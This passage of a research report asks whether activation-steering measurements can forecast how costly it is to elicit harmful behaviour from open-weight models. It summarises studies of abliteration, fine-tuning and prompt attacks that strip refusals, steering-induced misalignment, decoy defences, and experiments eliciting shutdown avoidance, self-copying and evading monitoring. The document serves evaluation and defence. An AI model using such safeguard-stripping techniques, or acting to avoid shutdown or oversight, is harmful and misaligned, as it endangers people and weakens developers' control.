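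Of 19 general traits, 16 responded to steering in Qwen but only seven in gpt-oss. One of the traits that gave trouble was "evil", because gpt-oss refused to write the evil answers that the researchers needed to build the vector. But Zeng and colleagues later elicited the trait by other means. The activation statistics that forecasters usually use come from the same kind of examples, so they may be hardest to obtain for the behaviours that matter most.

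Zeng and colleagues also tried to predict which traits would respond to steering, using only the model's unsteered scores and whether it refused to write examples. The predictions agreed with the full results for 92.5 per cent of traits in Qwen and 88.5 per cent in gpt-oss. Some of this agreement follows from their definition of a steerable trait, which also uses the unsteered score. A separate predictor, which used the steering vectors, reached rank correlations of about 0.6 on traits left out of its training data. Zeng and colleagues don't report whether it did equally well on harmful traits.

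Hundia and colleagues tested only safety-related behaviours, so their work offers no comparison with harmless traits, but it does show that the behaviours they tested respond unevenly to steering. On Qwen, with vectors averaged over the whole answer, steering barely raised survival instinct above its starting level at any layer.

### Distance without spread

Bas and Novak also tested whether the distance between the average activations of the two sets of examples predicts steering success, and found that it does not. Across the 50 behaviours, the Pearson correlation was −0.045 and the Spearman correlation −0.122. With 50 observations, the 95 per cent interval for the Pearson correlation runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, which rules out a strong relationship but not a weak one. They also describe separation in one place as a difference in activations and in another as a difference in trait scores,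 so it is unclear exactly what they measured.

If they did measure distance between activations, the result need not contradict the success of measurements that divide distance by spread. Suppose that for one behaviour the two averages lie 10 units apart, and examples typically stray 10 units from their average. For another, the averages lie 4 units apart, and examples typically stray by 1. The first behaviour has the larger distance, but its discriminability index, $d'$, is 1, compared with 4 for the second. If the examples follow a normal distribution, 31 per cent of them lie closer to the wrong average for the first behaviour, compared with 2 per cent for the second. Braun found that behaviours with overlap like that of the first were harder to steer.

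Distance also rises with noise. If $\hat\mu$ is the measured difference between two averages, each from $n$ independent examples, and $\mu$ is the true difference, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\mu\|^2 = \|\mu\|^2 + \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^{+}) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^{-})}{n}$$

where the two traces are the total variances of the two sets. If the true squared distance is 25 and the variances add up to 400, the expected squared distance is 65 with ten examples on each side and 29 with a hundred. This fits another observation by Bas and Novak: as they added examples, the measured distance shrank but steering improved. Dividing by the total variance largely removes the problem. The noise then adds $1/n$ to every behaviour's ratio, which doesn't change their order if each behaviour has the same number of examples.

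The choice of model may matter too. Bhattarai and Alhanai found vector length uninformative only in Llama models, and Bas and Novak used a Llama model. Bhattarai and Alhanai's signal-to-noise ratio did well on safety datasets too. Bas and Novak's null result is therefore good evidence against using raw distance, but weak evidence against using ratios.

### How strength, size and layer affect misalignment

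Training a model on one narrow kind of bad conduct can make it misbehave in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. Cao, Lou and colleagues found in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) that steering can produce the same effect without changing the weights. They steered six open-weight models with vectors derived from a narrow task, then gave them harmful requests from two standard test sets. An answer counted as misaligned only if a grader judged it both harmful and coherent. The models gave misaligned answers to at most 4.3 per cent of requests without steering and to between 11 and 62 per cent with it, depending on the model and test set.

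As Cao and colleagues increased the steering strength on one model, Qwen 3.5 27B, the misalignment rate rose from 0.3 to 37 per cent, then fell to 13 per cent and finally to zero. The zero does not mean the model had become safe again, because only 4 of its 313 answers at the highest strength were coherent enough to count.

Harmless traits show the same rise and fall, so dangerous dispositions seem to follow their pattern in this respect. The similarity helps forecasters only if they can estimate how wide the range of effective settings is. An evaluator who tried only a weak and a very strong setting on this model would have seen almost no misalignment.

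The results varied with size, but not in a simple way:

| Model | First test set | Second test set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 18% | 27% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 20% | 40% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 23% | 35% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 58% | 62% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 11% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 34% |

Within the Qwen 3.5 family, the rate rose steadily with size on one test set but peaked at the middle size on the other. The two Qwen models of about 30 billion parameters differed much more from each other than the three sizes of Qwen 3.5 did. Cao and colleagues used the same steering strength for all six models, though the best strength probably varies between them, so a low rate could mean either a resistant model or a badly chosen strength. In Qwen 3.5 27B, steering a group of middle layers worked best, and steering layers only slightly later had almost no effect.

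The results from Cao and colleagues are good evidence that steering can bring out dangerous dispositions in several model families. They did not compare those results with directional agreement, granularity or the signal-to-noise ratio, so their work doesn't show that the same measurements predict how long the search will take.

### What steering costs in competence

A model disposed to behave harmfully can still be incompetent, and steering may make it less competent. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models with seven or eight billion parameters towards and away from seven behaviours, including refusal, survival instinct and corrigibility, to measure how far steering can go before it damages a model's abilities.

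He chose each layer by its effect on the behaviour alone. He then picked the coefficient with the largest effect among those that kept losses within a fixed budget on three tests, which covered academic knowledge, science and common sense. The budget was 1, 3 or 5 percentage points of accuracy on each test. He called the resulting trade-off the behaviour–capability frontier. Finally, he froze each setting and tested it on new questions. There were 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction:

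| Accuracy budget | Combinations with a setting within budget | Settings that passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

To pass, a setting had to keep both its effect on the behaviour and its accuracy. The effects on behaviour ranked in nearly the same order on the original and new questions, with a rank correlation of 0.945. Most failures under the strictest budget came from lost accuracy.

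The 1-point limit on accuracy loss may be stricter than it looks, because Raj required the lower end of a confidence interval to stay within it. Suppose steering changes whether the model is right on 5 per cent of 1,500 questions, with half becoming right and half becoming wrong. Overall accuracy is unchanged, but the interval extends to a loss of about 1.1 points, so the setting fails.

Even settings that met the 3-point budget could damage other abilities. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, fell by 10.2 points on average. That estimate is rough, since each condition used only 64 problems and the loss was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 combinations.

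Measuring only a model's willingness to comply overstates usable harm, because steering can also make its answers less accurate. Suppose that steering raises the share of dangerous requests a model complies with from 5 to 80 per cent, but lowers the accuracy of its answers from 60 to 50 per cent. The share of requests that get a correct answer then rises from 3 to 40 per cent. It would have risen to 48 per cent if accuracy had stayed the same. The increase is still large, and it can be larger for more capable models, as Dombrowski and colleagues found when they removed safeguards from models of different sizes.

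The loss of accuracy can also be far greater. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measured how much accuracy models lose when someone gets past their refusals, mostly with specially written prompts. One attack reduced accuracy on GSM8K by up to 91 per cent. Attacks with similar success rates had very different effects on accuracy, and more capable models did not lose less. Steering may do less damage than the worst of these attacks, but a forecaster can't infer the damage from how often a model complies.

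Raj also found that steering affected multiple-choice answers and free text differently. In free text, steering raised and lowered sycophancy as intended. Steering against refusal lowered its average score from 2.62 to 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4, but steering towards refusal did not raise it. Hallucination rose slightly with steering in either direction. A predictor that works on multiple-choice questions about safety may therefore fail on the free-text answers an attacker wants.

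### An experiment that would decide the matter

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether predictors learned from harmless traits can forecast how much searching it takes to elicit dangerous ones. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* predicts, before any intervention, how steering one of 67 behaviours will affect the others, but it does not predict how many trials a search will take.

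A better test would pair each harmful disposition with a harmless one and steer both in several model families. For example, talking in riddles could be the harmless match for deceiving the user. The paired behaviours should have examples in the same format, answers of similar length and similar scores without steering. Otherwise a difference between them might come from the test questions or the unsteered scores. Billa gives the same advice after finding that differences in prompt format and in the number of possible answers hid the geometric signal.

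Every search should use the same optimiser, range of settings and budget. The outcome should be the number of trials needed to reach an absolute threshold fixed beforehand. A sensible threshold would require a minimum grade for the behaviour, a minimum grade for coherence, and at most a small loss of accuracy on harmless questions about related subjects. Unlike T95, this measure would not count a barely harmful answer as a success just because the search found nothing better.

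Researchers would also have to specify the predictors in advance, including the examples, the layers and the formula that turns measurements into a number of trials. Pinto did this before testing a new model, and so found that the predictor failed.

The test should hold out whole behaviours and whole model families. The most informative test would train the predictors only on harmless traits, then apply them to harmful traits in a model family absent from the training data. If the forecasts ranked the harmful traits correctly but underestimated how hard they all were to elicit, as the results for "evil" tentatively suggest, a single correction might be enough. If the ranking was also wrong, evaluators would need data from searches for harmful behaviour.

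Forecasts are worth testing on held-out model families because they can fail without data from the family. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tried to predict which of two routes of attack would work better against AI agents. Predictions based on a model's own results on other tasks picked the better route 77 per cent of the time. Without any data from the model's family, the chosen attacks succeeded only 30.5 per cent of the time, compared with 37.5 per cent for always using one default route.

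Many of the searches for harmful behaviour will probably reach their trial limit without succeeding, and the analysis should treat that limit as a lower bound on the number of trials needed. In the earlier example, three of five searches succeed, at trials 4, 9 and 15, and two fail after 50. If every trial had the same chance of success, the best estimate of that chance would be total successes divided by total trials, or 3/128. The expected number of trials is then about 43, well above the 25.6 that comes from counting each failure as 50. The chance isn't constant in a search that learns from earlier trials, so a serious analysis would need a more flexible model, but it would still treat unfinished searches as lower bounds.

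Unfinished searches also affect how to score a ranking. A search that succeeds at trial 9 is shorter than one that fails after 50 trials, so that pair can be used to score a predictor. Two failed searches can't be ranked against each other, which leaves nine usable pairs out of ten in this example. The share of usable pairs that a predictor puts in the right order is a fair measure of how well it ranks behaviours.

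### Simple forecasts to beat

A predictor of elicitation effort is useful only if it beats simpler methods, the simplest of which is to predict the average for every behaviour. Algorithm selectors in optimisation have often failed to beat this kind of baseline on new problems, so activation measurements might fail too.

Another baseline is to run a few small trials. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, five trial attacks on the target model raised the success rate to 44.1 per cent, close to the 46.5 per cent from always choosing the better route. For steering, an evaluator could try five random settings on ten questions each, which takes 50 answers, half as many as one full trial in the searches by Robertson and colleagues. If the results of these trials predict search effort as well as activation geometry does, there is little reason to measure the geometry.

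The most sophisticated baseline extrapolates from how often the model shows a behaviour in a sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) develops a way to do this for prompts. The method is meant to predict, for example, whether any of 90,000 prompts would elicit dangerous information, after a test of 900 prompts that all apparently failed.

A prompt that fails once may still succeed one time in a million. Jones and colleagues call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, $p$. In many of their experiments, they computed the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful answer, which takes a single pass through the model and no generated text. They then converted each probability to a score:

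$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

The score rises with $p$. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and minima, suggests that for high scores, the share of prompts above a given score should shrink exponentially. If $S(\psi)$ is that share, then

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

with $a$ negative. They estimated $a$ and $b$ from the ten highest scores in the sample. The score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds has $S = 1/n$, so it is approximately $-(\ln n + b)/a$.

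In practice, this means that $-\ln p$ for the best prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose that an evaluator measures the first two rows below and extrapolates the others:

| Rarity of the prompt | Elicitation probability | $-\ln p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.000001 | 13.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0001 | 9.2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 | 6.1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.017 | 4.1 |

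Each value of $-\ln p$ is two-thirds of the one above. After testing 1,000 prompts without seeing a harmful answer, the evaluator could forecast that the most effective of 100,000 prompts would produce one in about 1 of every 60 attempts.

When 900 prompts were used to forecast the result for 90,000, the extreme-value method's predictions for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across all the sample sizes tested for the single best prompt, 72 per cent of predictions were that close. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If the 72 per cent and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It underestimated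 the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the extreme-value method.

The method assumes that attackers draw prompts independently from the same distribution as the evaluator and don't learn from failed attempts. A real attacker can vary a prompt that nearly worked, and so may succeed in far fewer attempts than forecast. The method also depends heavily on ten observations, which can differ a lot between samples.

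To apply Jones and colleagues' extrapolation method to steering, an evaluator would draw random steering settings instead of random prompts and record how likely each setting is to produce the behaviour. The method suits large searches, such as those that steer several layers at once. It works poorly for searches over one layer and one coefficient, where there may be only about 1,200 settings and no rare extremes to extrapolate to. The smallest samples Jones and colleagues used contained 100 prompts, twice the number of trials in the standard steering search.

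### How large the experiment would need to be

The experiment needs many more behaviours than existing studies have used. With 30 harmful and 30 harmless behaviours, the correlation between a predictor and search effort would have to be, for example, 0.60 in one group and 0.16 in the other for the difference to be statistically significant. With 100 in each group, a difference between 0.60 and 0.39 would be enough.

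Running three searches for each of 200 behaviours in six model families would mean 3,600 searches. If each takes 3.75 processor-hours, as on Gemma 3 27B, the total would be 13,500 processor-hours, or about $37,000 at the rental price used earlier. Writing the definitions and checking that the graders can recognise each behaviour would probably cost more than the searches. The researchers could publish their forecasts and the number of trials each search took, but withhold the harmful steering vectors and the settings that worked.

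## Whether the cost of steering reveals the cost of the cheapest attack

Even a perfect forecast of steering effort would cover only one way to attack a model. An attacker could also prompt the model, edit its weights or fine-tune it, and will presumably take whichever route costs least. If each cost below is the cost of reaching the same harmful threshold, the one that matters to a developer is

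$$C = \min(C_{\text{prompt}},\ C_{\text{steer}},\ C_{\text{edit}},\ C_{\text{tune}})$$

The cheapest attack can't cost more than steering, so an accurate forecast of the cost of steering gives only an upper bound on the cost of the cheapest attack. Suppose steering costs 400 dollars, fine-tuning 60, editing about the same, and prompting 15. The cheapest attack then costs 15 dollars, and it still costs 15 if the developer finds a way to double the cost of steering to 800.

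A low forecast is therefore more informative than a high one. If steering costs 5 dollars, the model is cheap to attack whatever the other routes cost, but if it costs 400 dollars, the developer has learned almost nothing about the model's safety, because another route may cost less. The steering forecast also assumes a particular way of building the vector, and *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that even random directions sometimes raise harmful compliance.

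The formula slightly underestimates attackers' costs because it assumes they know the cheapest route in advance. An attacker who wastes 100 dollars on steering before trying a 15-dollar prompt pays 115 dollars.

### What correlated costs would add

A forecast of the cost of steering would be more useful if the costs of different attacks rose and fell together. For example, if prompting always cost a twenty-fifth as much as steering, a steering cost of $400 would imply a prompting cost of $16, and $800 would imply $32.

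The number of trials would have to correlate strongly with the cost of the cheapest attack, because granularity forecasts the number of trials only weakly. Robertson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.44 between granularity and the number of trials. If the number of trials correlated at 0.6 with the cost of the cheapest attack (an invented figure), and granularity had no other connection to that cost, granularity would correlate with it at 0.44 × 0.6 = 0.26 and account for about 7 per cent of its variation.

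Low correlation between the costs of different routes also makes the cheapest attack cheaper on average. Suppose each route is equally likely to cost 20 dollars or 100, for an average of 60. If the costs are perfectly correlated, the cheapest route also averages 60. If there are two routes with independent costs, both cost 100 dollars only a quarter of the time, so the cheaper one averages 40. With four independent routes, the cheapest averages 25.

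There is some theoretical reason to expect prompting and steering to move together. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models the odds that a language model shows a trait, such as a persona, as

$$\log(\text{odds}) = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $m$ is the steering strength, $N$ is the number of examples of the trait in the prompt, and $b$ reflects how likely the trait was to begin with. The other letters are constants fitted to data. With $a = 2$, $\gamma = 1.5$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $b = -6$, reaching even odds takes either 16 examples or a steering strength of 3. If $b = -3$ instead, it takes either 4 examples or a strength of 1.5. A trait that starts out less likely is therefore harder to bring out with either method. But $a$ and $\gamma$ are separate constants, so a trait can respond well to steering and poorly to examples.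 The formula also gives the strength needed, not the number of trials it takes to find a setting.

*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) offers a little direct evidence. When Llama 2 13B took on different personas, the position of its activations along the refusal direction correlated at 0.95 to 0.98 with the success of a prompt attack. But judging by the published p-values, each correlation is based on only about five data points, and the model is old.

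### Eleven attacks on 65 models

The largest relevant dataset comes from Che, Casper and colleagues' *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). They used eight methods to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama 3 8B and saved eight versions per method, each at a different stage of training. Adding one model from earlier work gave them 65 models. They ran five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks on these models and measured how much each attack raised accuracy on biology questions.

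Three components explained 89 per cent of the variation in the success of the 11 attacks. If the attacks had been unrelated and equally variable, any three components would have explained about 27 per cent, or a little more by chance. Attacks on the activations, which are the closest to steering, tended to succeed on the same models as prompt attacks. So did pruning (deleting some of the weights) and fine-tuning on harmless text.

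Fine-tuning aimed at the removed knowledge behaved differently from the other attacks, and it was usually the most effective. The better of two such attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. It did so on 60 of 65 when the UK AI Security Institute supplied prompt attacks that the defending researchers had not seen. Fine-tuning may therefore be both the most important attack for a steering forecast to track and the one least related to steering.

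Prompting and tampering can differ widely in how much knowledge they recover from the same model. One defence lowered accuracy on four-choice questions from 70 to 26 per cent, about what guessing would give. The best prompt attack raised accuracy to only 28 per cent, while the best tampering attack raised it to 66. An evaluator who knew only the prompting result would have concluded that the knowledge was almost impossible to recover.

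These correlations may not hold more widely. All 65 models derive from a single model, and most are successive checkpoints from the same few training runs, so they provide far fewer than 65 independent observations. Che and colleagues also measured how much a fixed attack achieved rather than the cost of reaching a threshold.

They repeated the work on nine models that other groups had fine-tuned, mostly to refuse harmful requests. Refusal is closer to the kind of disposition that forecasts based on steering are about. Fine-tuning again tended to do better than prompting, but they found no reliable correlation between tampering and prompt attacks, and nine models are too few to show whether one exists.

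### Defences that protect one route

Even if the costs are correlated now, developers can break the correlation by defending one route and neglecting the others. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. Two of the defences, TAR and SEAM, target harmful fine-tuning. TAR trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, while SEAM tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general ability. Kuo and colleagues added a third, ART, which trains the model against simulated attempts to edit refusal out of its weights. The figures are the percentages of harmful requests on which each attack succeeded:

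| Defence | Fine-tuning | Editing |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond ordinary safety training | 76.6 | 99 |
| SEAM | 73.4 | 98 |
| TAR | 50.4 | 83 |
| ART | 76.8 | 65 |
| TAR and ART together | 43.0 | 67 |

ART made editing much less successful but did not change the success rate of fine-tuning. Across these five versions and three others, the two success rates have a correlation of about 0.41, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.41 to 0.86. Excluding the three versions with ART, which defends against editing in particular, raises the correlation to about 0.78, but the sample is tiny.

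The rates for the two routes aren't directly comparable, because editing counted as successful on a request if any of up to 96 settings worked. The results also depend on the set-up, since editing succeeded against TAR only 26 per cent of the time in another of Kuo and colleagues' experiments, which used the same base model and test set.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports similar weaknesses in three open-weight models, including one with safety built into its pretraining and another with a self-destructive safeguard. Attacks on the prompt or the activations, which required no training, substantially increased harmful answers. The study recommends testing prompts, activations and weights before a release. Testing all three takes more work than a steering forecast, but it allows for an attacker who picks the best route. Hossain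 and colleagues likewise judge a model by the most damage any of their tampering attacks can do.

### Two ways of editing, two different answers

Even attacks of the same kind can differ in how much effort they take. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) tested abliteration, the common name for editing refusal out of a model's weights, on five older models and their newer counterparts. Young gave every method the same nominal search budget and the same limit on how much it could disturb the model's ordinary output, then counted how many of 972 harmful requests each edited model still refused.

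Some of the methods first estimate one or more refusal directions, much as steering does. After edits with these methods, the newer models' refusal rates ranged from 1 percentage point lower than their predecessors' to 37 points higher. Another method adjusts the weights without estimating a direction, and after its edits the newer models' refusal rates ranged from 26 points lower to 34 points higher. It held up better than the direction-based methods on the newer Gemma and OLMo models, but seemed to hold up worse on one of the Qwen models.

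Each result for the direct method comes from a single run, and some of the comparisons changed with the budget. Still, a forecast based on refusal directions is more likely to track methods that use those directions than methods that don't. This is a problem if attackers are moving away from using refusal directions.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 small models, including many that differed only in the random seed for pretraining. Among pairs that differed only in that seed, the same one of 91 prompt templates worked best on both models in only 27 per cent of cases. A developer therefore can't tell from the training data and method alone which prompt will be most effective.

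This doesn't protect the model much. The best-performing 10 per cent of prompts on one model were about 93 per cent as effective on a model from another pretraining run on the same data. An attacker can also try several prompts from a published list.

Averages can also hide the cheapest attack. In *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), 30 prompt attacks on gpt-oss-120b succeeded 9 per cent of the time on average. Half never worked, but one succeeded 82 per cent of the time. A steering measurement that predicted the average perfectly would have missed that attack, which is the one that matters to an attacker.

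### The first attacker and everyone after

Most people who use an altered model never have to alter one. Concordia AI and Z.AI (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, distinguish four kinds of actor. (Concordia AI works on AI safety, and Z.AI is a Chinese developer of open-weight models.)

- Ordinary users don't modify weights. They rely on published prompts and ready-made tools.
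- Skilled developers can edit or lightly fine-tune a model on a single machine.
- Professional teams can fine-tune a whole model and build agents around it.
- Well-resourced actors have money, data and expertise comparable to a developer's.

In the framework, a professional team or a well-resourced actor can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. The first attacker pays $C$ to strip the safeguards. If finding and running a published copy costs $c$, everyone else pays the smaller of $C$ and $c$. Raising $C$ from 60 dollars to 6,000 makes no difference to later users as long as somebody still pays it and shares the result.

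10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original models without safeguards uploaded to the hosting site Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. Users had repackaged these into 8,164 compressed copies, many of which run on ordinary computers. At least 1,055 accounts produced originals and at least 1,011 redistributed them, with three accounts making 52 per cent of the copies. Only 24 per cent of the producers also redistributed models, so deleting an original can leave many copies available from other accounts.

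The first attack is also getting easier to carry out. After an automated editing tool appeared in late 2025, the number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338. WYSU (2026), a US public radio station, reported in May that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by abliteration, up from about 600 in 2024.

People download models without safeguards far more often than they make them. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 such models on the same site, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. At that average, an attack that cost a million dollars would come to about 65 dollars per download, and the people downloading the model wouldn't have to pay that. *What does abliteration actually cost*, a forum post, describes a single altered Qwen model with about 216,000 downloads. Downloads overstate the number of users, since one person or program may fetch the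 same model many times. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* reports almost no guardrails on models of this kind, so later users seem to get the unguarded model they wanted.

The first attacker's cost still matters in some cases. Running the largest models takes expensive hardware and some expertise, so $c$ isn't always close to zero. But 10a Labs found that 41 per cent of altered models had between three and eight billion parameters, which is small enough to run on many home computers. A well-resourced actor may also prefer to keep an altered model private.

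Most published versions differ from the original model only in refusing less. Someone who wants a model with an unusual disposition, such as a tendency to deceive users about one particular subject, may find no ready-made copy and have to create one. A forecast of steering effort is more relevant to that person than to someone who only wants a model that complies.

### Training a model to score well

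If a steering forecast influenced whether a developer could release a model, the developer would have a reason to seek a more favourable forecast. Some ways of getting one would make the model harder to attack, but others would only change the measurement.

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, shows that developers can change the geometry of refusal by rewording the refusals in the training data. Safety datasets often contain refusals that begin with the same few words. Labunets argues that this repetition pushes many activations in the same direction during training, so an attacker can remove refusal by removing that direction.

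The measure is stable rank, roughly the number of directions across which a set of vectors is spread. For a matrix $M$ whose rows are the vectors, it is

$$\mathrm{sr}(M) = \frac{\|M\|_F^2}{\|M\|_2^2}$$

The stable rank is the total squared length of the vectors divided by the largest amount of it that lies along any one direction. For the opening words that the model learns to produce, this reduces to 1 divided by the share of the most common opening. If 80 per cent of refusals begin with the same word, the stable rank is 1.25. If refusals are split equally among ten openings, it is 10.

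In experiments on OLMo 2 1B, a small open-weight model, more varied openings went with a higher stable rank in the activations and made removing a single direction less effective. A model trained this way would probably also show lower directional agreement for refusal, so a forecaster would predict a longer search. That prediction might well be right for attacks that use one direction. But nobody has shown that varied openings make fine-tuning harder, and ART's failure to make it harder is a reason to doubt that they do.

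Decoys, which are misleading directions planted in a model as a defence, are more worrying. Young reports that they reduced the success rate of an automated editing attack on Llama 3 8B from 88.7 to 18 per cent. Decoys corrupt the comparison between contrasting examples, and steering forecasts use the same kind of comparison. A developer could therefore make a model look very hard to steer while leaving it open to attacks that don't estimate a direction.

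Training a model for a plausible substitute for resistance to steering, such as the ability to detect it, can make the model weaker. *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports training seven models to notice when someone was steering them, and the best detected it up to 95.5 per cent of the time. But the trained models were easier to steer on a test of factual questions, by 4 to 25 percentage points, and without any steering they complied with harmful requests up to 22 points more often.

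Evaluators could reduce these problems by checking each forecast against attacks that the developer hasn't seen, as Che and colleagues did with the UK institute's prompts. If training improved a model's forecast but didn't make the model more resistant to the hidden attacks, the forecast would no longer measure how easily harmful behaviour can be elicited.

### Steering by the wrong people

Hoscilowicz (2026) argues in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* that a model that was hard to steer by every route could be dangerous in another way. The paper distinguishes authorised steerability, the ability of developers and legitimate users to get the behaviour they intend, from unauthorised steerability, the ability of attackers to bring out forbidden behaviour. Safety requires high authorised steerability, for example so that a model stops when told to, while security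 requires low unauthorised steerability. Both may depend on the same responsiveness in the model, so making it harder to attack could also make it harder for its developers to control.

To measure this, he gave six Qwen3 models 76 scenarios designed to bring out behaviour such as avoiding shutdown, copying themselves or evading monitoring. He added a short text to each prompt that either encouraged such behaviour or forbade it, and another AI model judged the answers. The table gives the percentage of usable answers that showed the behaviour:

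| Model | Encouraged | Forbidden | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, pretrained only | 66 | 24 | 42 |
| 4B, trained to follow instructions | 72 | 4 | 68 |
| 4B, trained for longer reasoning | 82 | 10 | 72 |
| 30B, pretrained only | 60 | 25 | 35 |
| 30B, trained to follow instructions | 82 | 3 | 79 |
| 30B, trained for longer reasoning | 73 | 4 | 69 |

The comparison with the pretrained models is the best support for his argument. Instruction training made models of both sizes much better at following the text that forbade the behaviour, and also more likely to produce it when the text encouraged it.

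The experiment can't show that the two kinds of steerability must increase and decrease together. It used only short additions to prompts, not activation steering, and Hoscilowicz warns against reading anything into differences of a few points. He also reports no results for prompts without added text, so it is unclear how much of each gap came from encouragement and how much from prohibition. The results don't rule out a model that is easy to push towards caution and hard to push away from it, which is what a developer would want.

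McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found a similar tension in activation steering. When they steered Llama 3.3 70B off topic, it occasionally (in 3.8 per cent of cases) broke off, wrote that something was wrong and returned to the question while the steering continued. Stronger resistance could protect a model from attackers, but it could also block a developer's attempt to make the model safer, because the model can't distinguish the two kinds of steering.

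More selective defences may avoid some of the conflict. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, reports that protected models could still learn from harmless economics texts, which would preserve one useful kind of control while restricting a harmful one. But in Kuo and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B answered 68 per cent of general-knowledge questions correctly without TAR and only 47 per cent with it. Hoscilowicz concludes that keeping the weights private is the only widely used method that now reduces unauthorised steerability while keeping authorised steerability high.

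## Whether a forecast would improve release decisions

Besides publishing a model's weights immediately or keeping them private for good, a developer can delay the release to run more tests, let selected organisations use the model on its servers, or give the weights only to approved users. It can also move from one option to another over time. A forecast of elicitation effort improves the decision only if some possible result would change the developer's choice. Often no result would change it, either because the model is safe enough to release even without its safeguards or because the developer already expects attackers to remove them easily.

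### Marginal risk and the three zones

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a broad consensus that evaluators should judge openness by marginal risk. Marginal risk is how much releasing a model raises or lowers a risk compared with existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies. If anyone can already get the same help elsewhere, a release adds little risk even if people can remove the model's safeguards in minutes.

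In the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Concordia AI and Z.AI divide models into three zones:

| Zone | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that other people have stripped of safeguards or trained for harm | Publish the weights with documentation and watch for problems |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting sites take further measures | Release in stages, or restrict access to approved researchers, auditors or uses |
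| Red | The model crosses a red line, for example on biological or cyber attacks | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate again |

A forecast of elicitation effort matters mainly in the yellow zone. A green model is acceptable even after someone strips its safeguards, so the effort this takes doesn't affect the decision. Concordia AI and Z.AI judge a model's capability by what a well-resourced attacker could extract through fine-tuning, and the difference between a $5 and a $400 steering search would hardly matter to such an attacker.

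For yellow models, the remaining risk depends largely on whether safety training survives further training after release. Because this is hard to determine, Concordia AI and Z.AI think risk estimates for open-weight models should include wider uncertainty than those for closed ones. A good forecast could reduce that uncertainty, but it would have to cover fine-tuning as well as steering.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

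The framework's example of a staged release is Z.AI's own GLM-5.3. The company announced the model on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.AI gave access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August.

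The marginal risk of releasing GLM-5.3 depends on which other models an attacker can use. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports a score of 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting real software vulnerabilities. Two closed models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.0 and 76.5, so GLM-5.3 adds nothing for somebody who can use those freely. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before using their most capable models for this work. An attacker who would fail that check has to rely on open-weight models, and GLM-5.3 scored well above the previous leader among those, Kimi K3, which scored 32.2.

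The effort needed to elicit harmful behaviour can also be unimportant when a model's capabilities are weak, as with Kimi K3. In July, US and UK government institutes found that it did not run arbitrary code, the most severe outcome, on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 with their safeguards off. GLM-5.3 scored higher than Kimi K3, so this result is no reassurance about GLM-5.3.

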